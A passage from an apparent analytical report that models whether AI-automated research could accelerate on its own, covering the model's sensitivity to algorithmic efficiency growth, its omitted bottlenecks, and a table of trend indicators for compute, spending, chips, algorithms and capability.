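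The growth rate of efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. In the 20% of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, research never took off by itself, while in the 20% with the fastest, it did 85% of the time. The choice among the earlier estimates for algorithms has the same effect. Efficiency growth of 3× a year gives a ratio of 1.28, while the 1.6× suggested for a world without compute growth gives 0.55.

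A ratio just above one would also accelerate progress very gradually. In the long run of Tadepalli's model, the growth rate of technology rises with cumulative research raised to the power of the smaller ratio minus one. At a ratio of 1.07, ten times as much cumulative research, adjusted for duplication, makes progress only about 17% faster. The 49% therefore includes many cases that would look much like constant exponential growth for years.

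The model also leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If total research effort, including chips, grew about 3× a year, the first ratio would be 0.92 ÷ 1.10, or 0.84, and the efficiency condition would fail. Other published estimates of this ratio range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

Some assumptions have the opposite effect. The model assumes that people always keep some of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task. Tadepalli also assumes that an AI model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer, though success actually declines gradually as tasks get longer. Staff growth is measured since late 2022, but efficiency is measured only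 from April 2024 to November 2025.

### Signs that a constant rate is failing

If growth in training compute fell from 5× to 2.5× a year, the largest run would be half the projected size after one year and about a third after 18 months. Outside estimates of a run's compute can be wrong by a factor of two or three, so in data on published models the slowdown would be hard to distinguish from estimation error for at least a year. Chip sales, company accounts and data-centre construction would show it sooner.

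| Driver | Rate in the projection | Sign that it has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Cost of a run grows 3.5× a year | Data-centre companies cut budgets, or revenue grows more slowly than training costs |
| Compute per run | 5× a year | Runs reach nine months, or the record site takes much longer than seven months to double |
| Chip supply | 2.5× a year | Sales stay below the trend after Nvidia's new Rubin chips ship in volume |
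| Algorithms | 3× a year | New tests at fixed performance fall outside 1.5× to 10× |
| Capability | 14 ECI points a year | Several new record models in a row land on the same side of the line |

An acceleration in capability can appear sooner. If the time horizon started doubling every two months instead of every four, it would grow 8-fold in six months instead of 2.8-fold. But detecting the change requires a hard enough test. METR's suite was no longer hard enough by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, and the newsletter Understanding AI warned that the apparent acceleration on it could be a statistical artefact.

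A quarterly refit suits the chip and spending trends, because sales figures and company accounts come out every quarter. The capability trend needs refitting whenever a model sets a clear record, and the algorithmic rate whenever a new study tests it, or at least once a year. If AI is already speeding up research, a year is too long to wait. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the 11-week assessment.
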